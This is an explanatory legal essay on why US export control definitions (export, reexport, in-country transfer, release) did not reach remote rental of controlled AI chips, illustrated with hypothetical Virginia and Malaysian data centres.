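# Why US export control law did not reach remote cloud access to controlled AI chips

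## How chip rental and US export controls work

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. Since October 2022, a company in China has needed a US government license to receive them. For years, though, it could rent time on identical chips in a data center outside China and use them over the internet without a license.

US export control law covered the movement of items, which the regulations define as commodities, software and technology (roughly, technical know-how). Renting a chip moves none of these, because the chip stays in its rack while the customer, who may be in another country, uses it over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules, had held since 2009 that supplying computing power in this way is not an export, and it placed no general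 restriction on the practice until an interim final rule of November 19, 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, export controls before that rule did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. Two policy researchers, Heim and Egan, had described the same gap to BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023).

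### What the customer rents

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting out servers, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell it, as do smaller firms that deal mainly in AI chips. The provider buys the chips, installs them in servers, supplies power and cooling, and replaces whatever breaks. The customer never takes possession of the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, usually sits in a server with seven others, so a rental of 1,000 H100s comes to 125 servers.

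A customer that wants to train a language model signs a contract for a number of chips over a period of time, and the provider issues credentials for an encrypted connection to the servers. The customer's engineers use that connection to send their training data and training program. The program runs on the rented chips, whose memory holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Each chip processes a share of the data, calculates how the weights should change, and exchanges results with the other chips over cables inside the building. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights to disk.

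At the end, the customer downloads the final copy of the model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit office line can transfer in about twenty minutes. Alternatively, the customer leaves the model on the rented servers, where its own users send questions as text and receive text in reply. When the contract ends, the provider clears the disks and rents the same chips to another customer.

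For a customer who wants a trained model, renting chips can be almost as good as owning them, but the difference matters to anyone trying to control the chips. A seller has no practical way to see or change what a buyer does with a chip once it has shipped, whereas a cloud provider, as Heim and Egan point out, supplies computing power moment to moment and can cut it off at any time. The provider also already meters each customer's use for billing. Its records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, which is a fair guide to the size of an AI project but reveals little about its purpose. The records also don't establish who the customer is, so a provider that does not check identities may not know that the firm on the contract has a parent company in Shanghai.

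### Items, destinations and licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR, 15 CFR parts 730 to 774), mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a BIS rule on chip sales to China, cites section 1753 of the act as authority to regulate "exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) of items subject to U.S. jurisdiction." An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its end use or end user within one foreign country. All three require an item, and an item is "subject to the EAR" when it falls within BIS's jurisdiction, which covers US-origin goods and some foreign-made ones.

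An exporter who wants to know whether a shipment needs a license starts with the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a five-character classification number, a technical description, and the reasons for control, which determine which destinations require a license. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. BIS calls these and some related entries advanced computing items. The exporter must then consider who will receive the item and how they will use it, because part 744 of the EAR adds license requirements based on the end user or end use. These can apply even when the destination alone would not require a license.

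A license is permission for a particular transaction. BIS publishes the policy it uses to review applications. For chips, that policy has ranged from a presumption of approval to case-by-case review to a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses applications by default but can still approve them.

The EAR also sort countries into groups. The important one here is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. China includes Hong Kong for export control purposes. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules generally add it by name.

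### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS announced its first controls aimed specifically at AI chips on October 7, 2022. They required a license to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China or Macau, and they also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS justified the controls on military grounds, saying that AI models trained on such chips could help to design and use weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems.

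A year later, BIS rewrote the chip controls. It wrote in the preamble to the new rule that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as chips above them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The revised test therefore relies on total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

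A chip falls into the stricter tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. BIS added the density test so that buyers could not get around the limit by ordering more, smaller chips. A second tier, 3A090.b, covers some weaker chips on easier terms. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers are exempt from both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times 4,800, so it falls into the stricter tier regardless of its density or how it is marketed.

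The 2023 rule, in force from November 17 of that year, also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the allied and partner groups A:5 or A:6. D:1 and D:4 contain countries that raise national security or missile proliferation concerns, and BIS feared that chips sold there would end up in China. BIS generally reviewed applications for those destinations with a presumption of approval, but it reviewed applications for D:5 countries and Macau with a presumption of denial.

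Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a chip can go from there to Shanghai without entering the United States. US law reaches it through the foreign direct product rule. This rule makes a foreign-made item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it was produced directly with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was. The version for advanced chips applies when the item is bound for a destination or company within its scope. Because nearly every advanced chip plant depends on American tools, it covers practically all chips of the H100's class.

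A Chinese company can get around a control based on destinations by opening an office in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and were using and running data centers outside China. In response, it introduced a rule in 2023 that requires a license for sales of advanced computing items anywhere in the world if the seller knows that they are destined for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country. The bureau said it wanted to keep such companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to train AI models there.

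In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that absorbed this headquarters requirement for the stronger chips. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and exporters asked whether the older requirement had gone too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026) said that the older requirement still applied, so a company with a Chinese parent needed a license for these chips wherever it was located.

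So by late 2023 BIS had identified foreign data centers as a way around its controls and had acted against one form of this workaround. A Chinese company needed a license to buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia. But the license requirement depended on who would receive the chips. If a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent bought them for itself, the sale fell outside the headquarters rule as most practitioners understood it, even if its best customer was in Shanghai.

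### One customer and two data centers

The example from here on is a company headquartered in Shanghai that wants to use 1,000 H100s, which together have a TPP of about 15.8 million.

If a Chinese company buys the chips for delivery to Shanghai, the exporter needs a license. Until January 2026, the application faced a presumption of denial. Since then, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed exports from the United States to China case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 meets both limits. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers have sufficient supply, that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received, and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips. The application must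 also list remote users in China and several other countries. Chips sent to Shanghai directly from Taiwan also need a license and still face a presumption of denial, as do chips the company buys for its own site in Malaysia. A Chinese company may therefore now have a better chance of getting a license for chips in China than for the same chips abroad.

Now suppose that it rents.

**(a) Virginia.** The company rents the 1,000 chips from a US-owned provider, which bought them for use in the United States and keeps them in a data center in Virginia. Engineers in Shanghai log in, send their data and code, and download the trained model. The chips have not moved since the provider installed them, and it owns them before, during and after the rental.

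**(b) Malaysia.** The company rents the same number of chips from a Malaysian operator with a data center in Malaysia. The operator has no Chinese parent and bought its chips lawfully before November 2026. BIS was not then enforcing any license requirement for an ordinary sale to such a buyer. Malaysia was in none of the three D groups that the 2023 rule covered, and the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license, never took practical effect. The date of purchase matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, added Malaysia to the destinations that require a license. The chips crossed a border once, on the way to the operator, and do not move again when the Shanghai company logs in.

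The basis for US jurisdiction over an operator depends on its ownership and location. In Virginia, the operator is an American company on American soil. In Malaysia, the chips may be the only connection to the United States, so BIS can impose requirements on the operator only through its controls on the chips.

Case (b) has real counterparts. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported for the Associated Press that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centers, some of them in Malaysia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which would be an ordinary violation, an unlicensed shipment of hardware. In case (b), however, the chips stay in Malaysia and the operator told the truth when it bought them.

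Even on those assumptions, the legality of past rentals is open to some dispute. When BIS issued the November 2026 rule, it also made assertions about the legal status of earlier data center projects that had served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those assertions "significant but contestable."

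## When moving a chip counts as an export, reexport or transfer

Whether the Malaysian operator needed a license to rent to a Shanghai company depends on definitions in part 734 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. A license requirement applies only if the chips are subject to the EAR and someone exports, reexports or transfers them. The chips in Virginia and Malaysia both meet the first condition, but renting them out does not meet the second, with one possible exception in Malaysia.

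Part 734 sets out how far BIS has exercised its authority (section 734.1(c)), not the limits of what Congress allowed, so BIS could in principle have written these definitions differently.

### Which chips are subject to the EAR

Section 734.3 covers everything in the United States, including foreign goods in transit. It also covers US-origin items anywhere in the world, foreign-made items with more than a set share of controlled US content, and foreign-made items that fall under a foreign direct product rule.

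Virginia is easy. TSMC made the H100s in Taiwan, but they are now in the United States, and that is enough.

The chips in Malaysia are subject to the EAR because of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing items, which now covers chips of this class bound for "any location worldwide." The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced that worldwide scope, and BIS kept it when it rescinded most of that rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. The 2023 version covered only chips bound for countries that then required a license, or for companies headquartered in China. A batch that went straight from Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned operator in 2024 may therefore have been outside the EAR, unless it had some other connection to the United States. The example avoids this complication by having the Malaysian operator take delivery in early 2026.

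Being subject to the EAR imposes no license requirement by itself, as section 734.2(a)(3) makes explicit. The office chairs in the Virginia data center are subject to the EAR too. An obligation arises when someone does something with the item that the regulations cover, and for hardware that nearly always means an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. (BIS also regulates certain activities of Americans, such as support for weapons programs and military intelligence, whether or not a controlled item moves.)

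### Export

Under section 734.13, an export is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States," in any manner. The item must start inside the country and leave it. A stop on the way makes no difference, so chips that travel from Virginia to Shanghai through Singapore count as an export to China.

The definition does not name a responsible person. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's instructions for license applications, the applicant is the party with authority to "determine and control the export or reexport" of the items. In an ordinary sale, this party is usually the seller.

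In the Virginia rental, nobody ships the chips anywhere. Even moving them to Ohio or Puerto Rico would not be an export, because section 734.18 excludes movements among the states and US territories. When the customer downloads its model, data leaves the country but the chips do not, so any export question concerns the data. Access inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", but only when it reveals technology or source code to a foreign person. The definition does not cover hardware.

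Spacecraft are the one kind of hardware for which the definition does not require movement. If a person in the United States transfers the registration, control or ownership of certain spacecraft to someone in another country, or to a foreign national, that is an export wherever the spacecraft is. For other spacecraft, the same is true only if the recipient is in, or a national of, a D:5 country. This is presumably because a satellite in orbit can be sold without crossing a border, so a test based on shipment would not cover the sale.

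A similar clause for computers would have made the Virginia rental a much closer case, since a customer with exclusive use of 1,000 chips has a good deal of control over them. BIS wrote no such clause, so the Shanghai company could even buy the 1,000 H100s and leave them running in the same racks, and the purchase would not be an export under section 734.13. An export would occur when someone shipped the chips abroad.

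### Reexport

Section 734.14 applies nearly the same test between two foreign countries. An item subject to the EAR must go from one to the other by actual shipment or transmission. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already defined a reexport in those terms, before BIS rewrote many of its definitions in 2016. The section also includes the clause on spacecraft, and again has no comparable clause for computers.

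A foreign company with no office in the United States may be the party responsible for a reexport. In its guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns companies abroad that they may need a license to reexport a US-made item or to transfer it within a country.

The Malaysian chips were reexported once, when they traveled from Taiwan to the operator, and the sender had to determine whether that shipment required a license. If the operator later moves them to a site in Thailand, that will be a second reexport. But when engineers in Shanghai log in, the chips stay in Malaysia, and the user's location doesn't matter under section 734.14.

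### In-country transfer

Only the definition of an in-country transfer could plausibly cover a rental, because it is the only one of the three that does not require the chip to move. Section 734.16 defines such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user "within the same foreign country." Whoever causes the change would be responsible, which for a data center usually means its owner or operator.

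Virginia drops out at once, since the United States is not a foreign country. For Malaysia, the argument that BIS already controlled rental goes like this:

1. The operator was the end user of the chips when they arrived.
2. It then gave the use of them to a company in Shanghai, which became the new end user.
3. The chips were in Malaysia before and after, so this was an in-country transfer.
4. Since November 2023, an in-country transfer of advanced chips to a company headquartered in China has required a license.
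5. The operator therefore needed a license to rent.

If that is right, US export controls had no general gap in Malaysia for chips subject to the EAR, because the chips Chinese companies were renting had been transferred unlawfully and the operators were liable. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the second step of the argument.

In November 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* extended several of the end-use controls to in-country transfers. The University of Washington's glossary entry *Transfer* gives a definition that appears to date from that period. Under that definition, a transfer required a "shipment, transmission, or release" of items from one person to another within a single foreign country, so renting out a chip that stays in its rack would not have counted.

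The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the current definition in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which took effect on September 1 of that year. According to Wiley Rein's alert, BIS had already stated its position on rented computing power in 2009 and 2014. Both statements came before the wording on which the tenant argument relies, so neither can settle what that wording means.

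Still, BIS probably did not intend its 2016 rule to make renting out a server abroad count as a transfer. It presented the rule as an effort to clarify terms and reduce unnecessary burdens on exporters. The rule's summary mentions cloud computing, but only in connection with technology and software that people store or send electronically.

### Whether a tenant is an end user

The EAR define an end-user as the "person abroad that receives and ultimately uses the exported or reexported items." Forwarding agents and intermediaries do not count, but the end-user may be the purchaser or the ultimate consignee, the party abroad to whom the exporter is really sending the goods. The definition appears in both part 772, the general glossary, and section 748.5(f), which helps exporters fill in license applications.

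In a sale, the company that receives the chips usually also uses them. In a rental, the operator receives the chips, but the tenant has at least a fair claim to be the one who "ultimately" uses them. The definition of end user joins the two verbs with "and," so a tenant who never receives anything seems to fall outside it. An advocate for the tenant argument could reply that the operator falls outside it too, since it receives the chips but only rents them out, and somebody has to be the end user. The better answer is that the operator does use the chips, because supplying a service with a machine is a way of using it, just as an airline is the end user of its aircraft even though other people fly in them.

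How well that answer works depends on the arrangement. Three common ones, all in Malaysia, give different results.

**A shared cloud account.** The Shanghai company rents chips from the operator by the hour through a cloud account. It may get one set of chips on Monday and another on Tuesday, while a bank in Kuala Lumpur uses Monday's set. The operator is clearly the end user, because it took delivery of the chips, decides which chip runs whose program, and keeps them all for its own business. If the customer were the end user, every login by a new customer would be an in-country transfer. The operator would have to check the license requirements for each transfer, chip by chip, perhaps thousands of times a day. Nothing in the regulations suggests that BIS designed the definition to work that way.

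**A server the customer owns.** The Shanghai company buys its own servers and pays the operator for floor space, power and cooling, which is called colocation. The company is the purchaser and end user, and the operator only houses the servers. Since 2023, the sale has clearly required a license because of where the buyer is headquartered, even though the server is shipped to Malaysia and the company may only ever use it over a network.

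If the operator first rented its chips to the Shanghai company and later sold them to that company without moving them, the sale would be an in-country transfer to a Chinese-headquartered company and would need a license. That would be true even if the company kept using the chips over the same connection for the same work.

**A dedicated cluster on a long lease** is the arguable case. Suppose the operator reserves all 1,000 H100s for the Shanghai company for four years. Nobody else logs in, only the tenant's engineers have the administrator passwords, and by the end of the lease newer chips will have made these much less valuable. The tenant then has nearly the same use of the chips as an owner would.

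It is hard to argue that the tenant received the chips, because the operator took delivery of them, owns them, repairs them and can switch them off. A company can receive a server without touching it if someone else signs for it, as happens in colocation, and an advocate of the tenant argument would say that the operator did the same for its tenant. But a colocation landlord accepts the server on its customer's behalf, whereas an operator that leases out its own chips accepts them for itself.

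That distinction holds for an ordinary lease, where the operator is probably still the end user. But the operator begins to look like a buyer in name only if it waited to order the chips until the tenant had signed, paid for them with the tenant's deposit, and gave the tenant an option to buy them at the end of the lease.

If the seller knew about the arrangement, the original sale might have been a sale to a company with Chinese headquarters, and the legal problem would start there rather than with the lease. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and it can infer knowledge from willful avoidance of the facts, so a seller could not protect itself by choosing not to ask why a small Malaysian firm wanted 1,000 H100s.

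### How BIS has used the term

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS's) usage mostly supports treating the data center operator as the end user. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened an existing program to data centers. The program lets approved end users abroad receive specified items without a separate license for each shipment. Under the expanded version, the data center is the "validated end user," even though many data centers mainly sell computing power to others. The program's title is some evidence of whom BIS meant by "end user," though it does not define the term.

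The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China also distinguishes the holder of the chips from the people who log in to them. The Federal Register text requires the ultimate consignee to screen customers and prevent remote access by unauthorized parties. Its example of an unauthorized party is one that part 744 prohibits, which suggests that BIS thought remote access could be improper in some cases. But this requirement is a condition for getting a license, and BIS can set license conditions that go beyond what the general rules require.

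The Bureau of Industry and Security called its November 2026 control on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls." This suggests that the earlier controls did not cover remote access, because an agency has little need to extend a control to conduct it already covers. The wording is not conclusive, since agencies also write rules to settle doubts, but it weakens the claim that every earlier rental to a Chinese company was an unlicensed transfer.

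### Other obstacles to the tenant argument

Even if the tenant of a dedicated cluster is the end user, the change of end user must still happen "within the same foreign country." That phrase could describe the item, in which case it is enough that the chips stay in Malaysia, or it could describe the change, in which case the old and new end users may both have to be in Malaysia. On the second reading, renting to a remote tenant in Shanghai would be neither a reexport, because the chip has not moved, nor an in-country transfer, because the new user is in another country. This gap would close if the Shanghai company rented through a Malaysian subsidiary, since the new end user would then be in Malaysia and the headquarters rule is based on the parent's location.

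The State Department's rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, are also weak evidence against the argument. Their equivalent of an in-country transfer, defined in 22 C.F.R. § 120.52, covers new end uses and new end users, as section 734.16 does. But it also includes "a temporary transfer to a third party," a phrase that section 734.16 lacks.

The State Department would probably not have needed to mention temporary handovers separately if lending an item already changed its end user. The EAR has no such wording, which suggests that a temporary handover is not enough to count as a transfer under the EAR. This reading fits the preamble to BIS's 2016 rule, which said that where the two sets of regulations needed different controls, the differences should be clear. But the two agencies write their rules separately, and BIS may have thought the wording unnecessary.

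The other half of the definition is a change in end use. Here the argument does not depend on the tenant being an end user. The operator might remain the end user while the use of the chips changes, for example from fraud detection for Malaysian banks to training a Chinese language model.

Whether that is a change in end use depends on how broadly the use is described. The operator would say that it sold computing power before and still does. Section 734.16 does not define end use, so it gives no basis for choosing between a broad description and a narrow one. The operator's argument is weaker if it bought the chips for its own research and only later began renting out access to them.

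Before November 2026, even a change in the chips' use would usually not have required a license, because a transfer needs one only when another provision requires it. The headquarters rule depended on who the chips were for. The end-use controls covered particular purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. The supercomputer control covered machines in or bound for China or Macau, but these chips were in Malaysia. No provision made training a commercial model for a Chinese customer a restricted end use. The November rule added such a restriction, and it applies to changes of use after delivery.

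### Why Virginia and Malaysia differ

The location of the chips therefore matters more than the nationality of the company that runs them. The US government has far more practical power over the American provider, yet section 734.16 does not apply to chips in Virginia. A chip that never left the United States has not been exported, however long the lease and however completely the tenant controls it, and it cannot be reexported or transferred within a foreign country either. The definition of end-user also fits the tenant badly, since it refers to a person abroad who receives exported or reexported items.

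The Malaysian chips have already been reexported, and they remain subject to the EAR after delivery. Selling them to someone else in Malaysia is an in-country transfer, and shipping them to Thailand is a reexport. The operator may need a license for either, even though it is a foreign company dealing with its own property. A change in the chips' end use can also be a transfer. BIS could therefore restrict rental in Malaysia by requiring a license for an event its definitions already covered, but there was no such event for the chips in Virginia.

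Under these definitions, the Virginia provider could lease a building full of H100s to the Shanghai company without exporting anything, but the Malaysian operator would need a license to sell the same company a single server, even if the server never left its rack.

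## When data, software and know-how sent over a connection count as a release

Technology and software also count as items, and they can leave the country over a network connection. A good deal of information passes between Shanghai and the data center during a rental, so the provider may be exporting something even though the chips stay where they are.

Most of the relevant definitions come from the same 2016 rule that introduced the current wording on in-country transfers. In response to two comments on the draft, BIS (2016) said that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions: work by Americans on certain missile, chemical and biological weapons activities, and servicing an item in connection with a violation. Otherwise BIS regulates the movement of items, whether or not they move "in connection with a service." A cloud provider therefore needs no license merely to provide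 its service, but it may need one for any file or know-how it sends to the customer.

### What counts as a release

In the EAR, technology means information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. People can share this information in a blueprint or a phone call without shipping the item, so the regulations have a separate concept called release. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with a foreign person orally or in writing.

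An inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology. In the preamble to the 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that theoretical or potential access is not a release, and that a person who briefly sees a piece of equipment does not necessarily learn any technology from it. Visitors who tour the Virginia data center see racks of H100s but do not learn how to make the chips. A customer in Shanghai who sends in a program and gets back the results sees even less.

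A determined customer could still work out the size and speed of a chip's internal memories by timing small test programs, and the definition of a release covers any kind of inspection, not just visual inspection. But those details mainly help people write faster programs. They fall far short of the circuit layouts and manufacturing steps that a company would need to produce the chip, and an ordinary training run is hard to call an inspection.

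The definition mentions source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read. Object code is the translated version that the machine runs. A reader can learn from source code how the program works, which is presumably why BIS treats revealing it like revealing technology. A reader can learn much less from object code, but it is still software, so sending a copy out of the United States is an ordinary export. An engineer in Shanghai therefore receives an export if they download object code from a server in Virginia, but not if they only run it on that server.

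### Login credentials

The provider first sends a password or a digital key. In 2015 BIS proposed to define handing over the means of decrypting data as an export in itself. Commenters pointed out that this might make keys controlled items separate from the data they unlock, which BIS said it had not intended.

The final rule instead uses the term "access information," which covers decryption keys, network access codes, passwords and anything else that gives access to encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form. Two provisions apply to it:

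- **Section 734.19** covers the person who hands over the password. That person needs a license if sending the technology or software itself would require one, but only if they know that the password will lead to an unauthorized release.
- **Section 734.15(b)** covers the person who uses the password to cause a release, even if that person is also the one who receives the information. It has no knowledge requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a hacker who breaks into a technology database: the hacker is responsible for the release, not the unwitting victim.

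Whether sending a password requires a license depends on what the password unlocks. The Shanghai company's credentials unlock computing time and the files on the rented servers. If the provider had left confidential chip designs on those servers and knew that the customer's password would open them, sending the password would require the same license as sending the designs. An ordinary rented server contains no such material, so the provider can send the password without a license.

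In December 2024 BIS complicated this by adding rules on software license keys to section 734.19. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* explains that a key that lets someone use software now has the same classification as that software, and that a key for hardware is classified under the corresponding software entry. Read literally, this could include a cloud login, because it lets a customer use hardware. A provider in Virginia that emailed a login to a customer in Shanghai might then be exporting controlled software, and the amendment would have closed much of the gap.

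BIS probably didn't mean to require a license for cloud computing. BIS (2024) described the amendment as "clarifying controls on certain software keys" for items such as software tools, which would be an unlikely description of such a requirement. A license key normally unlocks a product the customer already has, while a cloud login identifies the customer's account to a provider that keeps running the machine itself. Still, the wording is broad enough that a cautious lawyer might have wanted BIS to confirm the narrower reading.

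### Software the customer downloads or only runs

The Shanghai engineers need a program to connect to the servers, and they may also download drivers and programming libraries to test their code at home. Each download from a US server sends software out of the country. The exporter is usually the company that supplies the software, which may be the cloud provider or the chip's manufacturer.

Most of these tools are free to anyone, and published software is generally not subject to the EAR. BIS guidance gives free apps posted online as a common example. To count as published, software must be available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, though copyright does not count as a restriction. Connection programs contain encryption, and BIS keeps some published encryption software under the EAR, but its guidance exempts publicly available mass-market encryption programs in object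 code.

Tools that a provider gives only to its own customers remain subject to the EAR, and the provider has to classify them. The software entries that correspond to 3A090 (chips) and 4A090 (computers) cover programs for developing or producing that hardware, not for running jobs on it. A tool that schedules training jobs would therefore usually need no license for China, unless the customer or its planned use triggered one of the restrictions in part 744. A program for designing advanced chips could well need one.

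Suppose the provider installs such a design program on the Virginia server, and the Shanghai engineers operate it through a remote screen. They see menus and their own drawings, but the program stays in Virginia and nobody reveals its source code, so the program has not been exported. This is true even if a careless setting would let the engineers copy it, because potential access does not count as a release.

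If an engineer copied the program to Shanghai, that would be an export, and the engineer would be responsible for it. The provider could also be liable if it had conspired with the engineer or had known that the engineer would take a copy without the required license. Copying a US-origin program from the Malaysian data center to Shanghai would be a reexport, and the same reasoning would apply.

### The customer's data and code

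When the Shanghai company uploads its training data and code to Virginia, it is sending them into the United States, and the EAR do not regulate imports. If it uploads them to Malaysia instead, the EAR usually do not apply, because a Chinese company is sending its own material from one foreign country to another.

The data would rarely be a problem in the other direction either. Information that does not meet the EAR's definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, and a collection of web pages is mostly not information for making or operating a controlled item. The training program is software, so it comes under BIS's jurisdiction once it is on the Virginia server, like other items in the country. If the company downloads it again, it is formally exporting its own code, but that would require a license only if the code were controlled for China or one of the restrictions in part 744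 applied. The same goes for any controlled technology in the data, such as American design files for a radar.

The EAR do contain an exclusion that helps cloud users, and it is easy to mistake it for the source of the gap. Under BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending or storing technology or software is not an export, reexport or transfer if the material meets four conditions:

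1. It is unclassified.
2. End-to-end encryption protects it, so that it is unreadable all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party has the means to decrypt it.
3. The encryption meets a US government standard called FIPS 140-2, or is at least as effective.
4. Nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country. Data passing through such a country on the internet does not count as stored there.

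In the 2016 preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that this exclusion could cover data moving between parts of a cloud provider's own network, as long as the data was properly encrypted before it crossed a border. An American manufacturer can therefore keep encrypted technical drawings with a provider that has servers in several countries, without needing a license each time the provider moves a copy. The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so a company can use the exclusion when it is only storing its own files.

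This exclusion does little to help the Shanghai company. A file it downloads to store in Shanghai fails the fourth condition. Training also normally requires the server to decrypt the data, and the second condition is not met if the provider holds the key. The exclusion covers only technology and software, not the use of the chips.

### Technical support

Support is the part of an ordinary rental most likely to involve controlled technology, because staff and customers explain things to each other. When the provider's engineer in Virginia answers a question from Shanghai, the provider exports any technology in the answer. If the Malaysian operator passes on US-origin technology, that is a reexport.

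Whether an engineer's advice is controlled depends largely on what it covers. Entry 4E001 on the control list covers technology for the "development," "production" or "use" of 4A090 computers, but the EAR defines "use" narrowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in 2016 that the word covers six activities (operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing), and that all six must be present when an entry controls "use" technology. An engineer who explains how to split a training job across 1,000 rented chips is helping with operation only, so the advice is not controlled as "use" technology.

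An engineer helping a customer make a program run faster can end up explaining how the chip works inside. If the engineer shares confidential details that someone would need to design or manufacture a comparable chip, that is a release of development or production technology, and sending it to China generally requires a license. Sharing the source code of a controlled program could require one too. The provider can rent out the chips without this problem, but it needs to be careful about what its support staff disclose.

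Suppose the Shanghai company sends two engineers to Virginia for a month. If the provider's staff reveal technology or source code to them there, the EAR treat this as an export to the engineers' home country, known as a deemed export. BIS determines the country from the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Canada counts as Canadian. US permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the rule does not apply to them. A similar release in Malaysia to an engineer from China could be a deemed reexport.

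In section 742.6(a)(6)(iv), BIS excluded deemed exports and deemed reexports from the license requirements of the chip controls. It probably did so because American chip companies employ many engineers from China and other restricted countries, who might otherwise have needed licenses to keep doing their jobs. License requirements in other parts of the regulations still apply, and the exclusion does not cover sending the same technology to Shanghai.

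The exclusion did not create the gap in remote access either. Without it, the provider might have needed a license to explain the H100's design to the two visitors. But the provider could still have let them run programs on the chips, because that reveals neither technology nor source code.

### The trained model

At the end of the rental, the company downloads its model weights. Its engineers start the download with their own credentials, so the company is the natural exporter, although the file leaves the provider's server. It is less clear what kind of item the weights are. Nobody writes or reads them as source code, and they generally don't explain how to build or operate anything else on the control list.

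In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The new entry, 4E091, classed the weights as technology. That BIS created a new entry suggests that the existing ones did not cover the weights.

The entry applied only to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. If training achieved 40 percent of that, the cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach the threshold. The Shanghai company's model would almost certainly have been below it, but a customer with 20,000 chips could have reached it in about five months.

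BIS never enforced the control, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the entry. The Shanghai company could therefore ordinarily download its model from Virginia without a license, unless part 744's restrictions on particular users and uses applied. Weights it trained in Malaysia would normally not be subject to the EAR, because they would be a Chinese company's own product and would never have been in the United States.

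## Why BIS treated rented computing power as a service

BIS formed its view of rented computing power well before anyone trained large AI models on it. In October 2008, a company asked the agency how the EAR applied to selling computing capacity over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied on January 13, 2009 with an advisory opinion, a written answer to one applicant about the facts it had stated. BIS issued opinions on related questions in 2011 and 2014.

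*Cloudy with a Chance of Fines* (Burns 2010) reports that the 2008 applicant was a cloud provider that BIS did not name. The provider told BIS that its customers used a pool of computers over the internet, either to store data or to run "pre-determined programs" on their own data. Most of the software customers needed was open source, and they needed no special knowledge of the system. The provider could not see which application a customer was running. BIS relied on this description and warned that different facts might lead to different obligations.

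### The service and the customer's results

The first of the applicant's five questions was whether the service was subject to the EAR if the provider transferred no controlled software or technology. BIS said it was not, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The provider keeps the computers and sends back the customer's own data after processing it.

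BIS's reasoning holds regardless of how many computers the customer uses, how fast they are or how long the contract runs. The applicant's customers ran pre-determined programs, while the Shanghai company writes its own, but this does not change what the provider ships. The reasoning therefore extends to 1,000 H100s. BIS did not discuss in-country transfers, so it left open the argument that a tenant with a long lease in Malaysia becomes the end user.

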